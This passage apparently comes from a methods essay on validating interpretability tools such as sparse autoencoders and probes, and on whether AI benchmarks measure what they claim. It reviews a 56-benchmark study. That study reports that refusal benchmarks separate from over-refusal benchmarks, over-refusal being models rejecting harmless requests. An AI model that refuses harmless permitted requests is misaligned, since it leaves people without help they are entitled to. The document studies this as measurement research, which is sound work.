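The second is the most important, and the researchers could have run it with data they already had. The dictionary had only about eight times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, so it might not contain a good latent for harmful questions. That would be a real weakness of the SAE, but we can't detect it from the published comparison.

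The human ratings also showed a smaller difference between the methods than the automatic readability scores did. Li and colleagues attribute this to raters avoiding the ends of the scale and mostly giving scores from 2 to 4. The automatic scores could also exaggerate the gap, because they are higher when tokens have similar meanings. A classifier trained on a single topic will tend to have such tokens, while a latent for a grammatical pattern may not, even if a linguist would easily understand it.

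### Fifty-six benchmarks

The largest study of this kind concerns AI benchmarks in general, so its correlations are across models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks for capabilities and safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each benchmark's developers said it measures, such as reasoning or bias. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the rest ranked the models.

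Safety benchmarks often failed to converge. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks for the same concept were frequently near or below zero. Capability benchmarks converged but didn't discriminate well. Correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were often as high as those within each group.

The method can detect a real distinction, since it did separate refusal from over-refusal, which is the tendency to reject harmless requests. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch a failure that refusal benchmarks miss, and models that did better on one kind of benchmark tended to do worse on the other.

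The correlation between two benchmarks often depended more on whether they shared a format than on whether they shared a concept. When Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation from both, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to whether a benchmark uses a language model as judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept no longer improved the prediction. Autointerp scores and many steering scores also come from language-model judges, so agreement between them may partly reflect how those judges tend to score.

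Some benchmarks seemed to measure a different concept than intended. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the model is told only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

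These results don't prove the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues note that a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate. They also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which can make scores on all capability benchmarks correlate. Their models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and reasoning and knowledge might be easier to tell apart among models of similar ability.

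A similar study of feature discovery would need dozens of methods or trained dictionaries, far more than the four SAEs in each comparison of SAEBench's scores.

### When agreement is misleading

Two methods can agree because both are wrong in the same way. A probe trained on leaky labels and a latent chosen with those labels may both track the leak rather than the concept. Even with clean labels, both use the same activations, so they are less independent than Campbell and Fiske would want. People's judgments of new texts and edits that change only the concept are better checks on either one.

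Correlations also depend on the sample, so features for French and for newspapers will look alike if all the French texts and no others come from newspapers. Mixing groups of objects can also create correlations. Suppose half of the features come from one method and half from another, and the second group scores $d$ standard deviations higher on two measures that are unrelated within each group. Across all the features, the measures will still correlate at

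$$r=\frac{d^2}{4+d^2},$$

which is 0.20 for $d=1$. Li and colleagues' 200 features were half neurons and half SAE latents, and the latents did better on every score. Some of the agreement they found, both within faithfulness and between faithfulness and readability, could come from this difference. Calculating the correlations separately for neurons and latents would remove it.

The hardest problem in comparing probes with SAEs is choosing a criterion. Researchers often validate a latent by showing that it agrees with a probe. This is reasonable if they only want to know what the latent represents, but unfair if the probe is one of the methods being compared. Suppose a probe classifies 90% of texts correctly. A latent that classified every text correctly would agree with the probe on 90% of texts, while a latent that made the same mistakes as the probe would agree on 100% and appear better.

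Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same mistake in psychology, where researchers might check a test for rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. If the two disagree, the psychiatrist may be wrong, and nothing justifies calling one the test and the other the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a new measure can become more trusted than an old one. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, and later trusted them more than touch because the readings were more consistent and fitted other facts, such as melting points.

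Evidence could show in the same way that a latent is more accurate than a probe, but only if it is independent of both. The simplest such evidence is a set of texts on which the two disagree, labelled by people who have seen neither score. For a yes-or-no concept, exactly one of the two methods is right on each of these texts, so the one that matches more of the labels is more accurate. Edits like Klein's can then show whether that method responds to the concept or to something that usually accompanies it.
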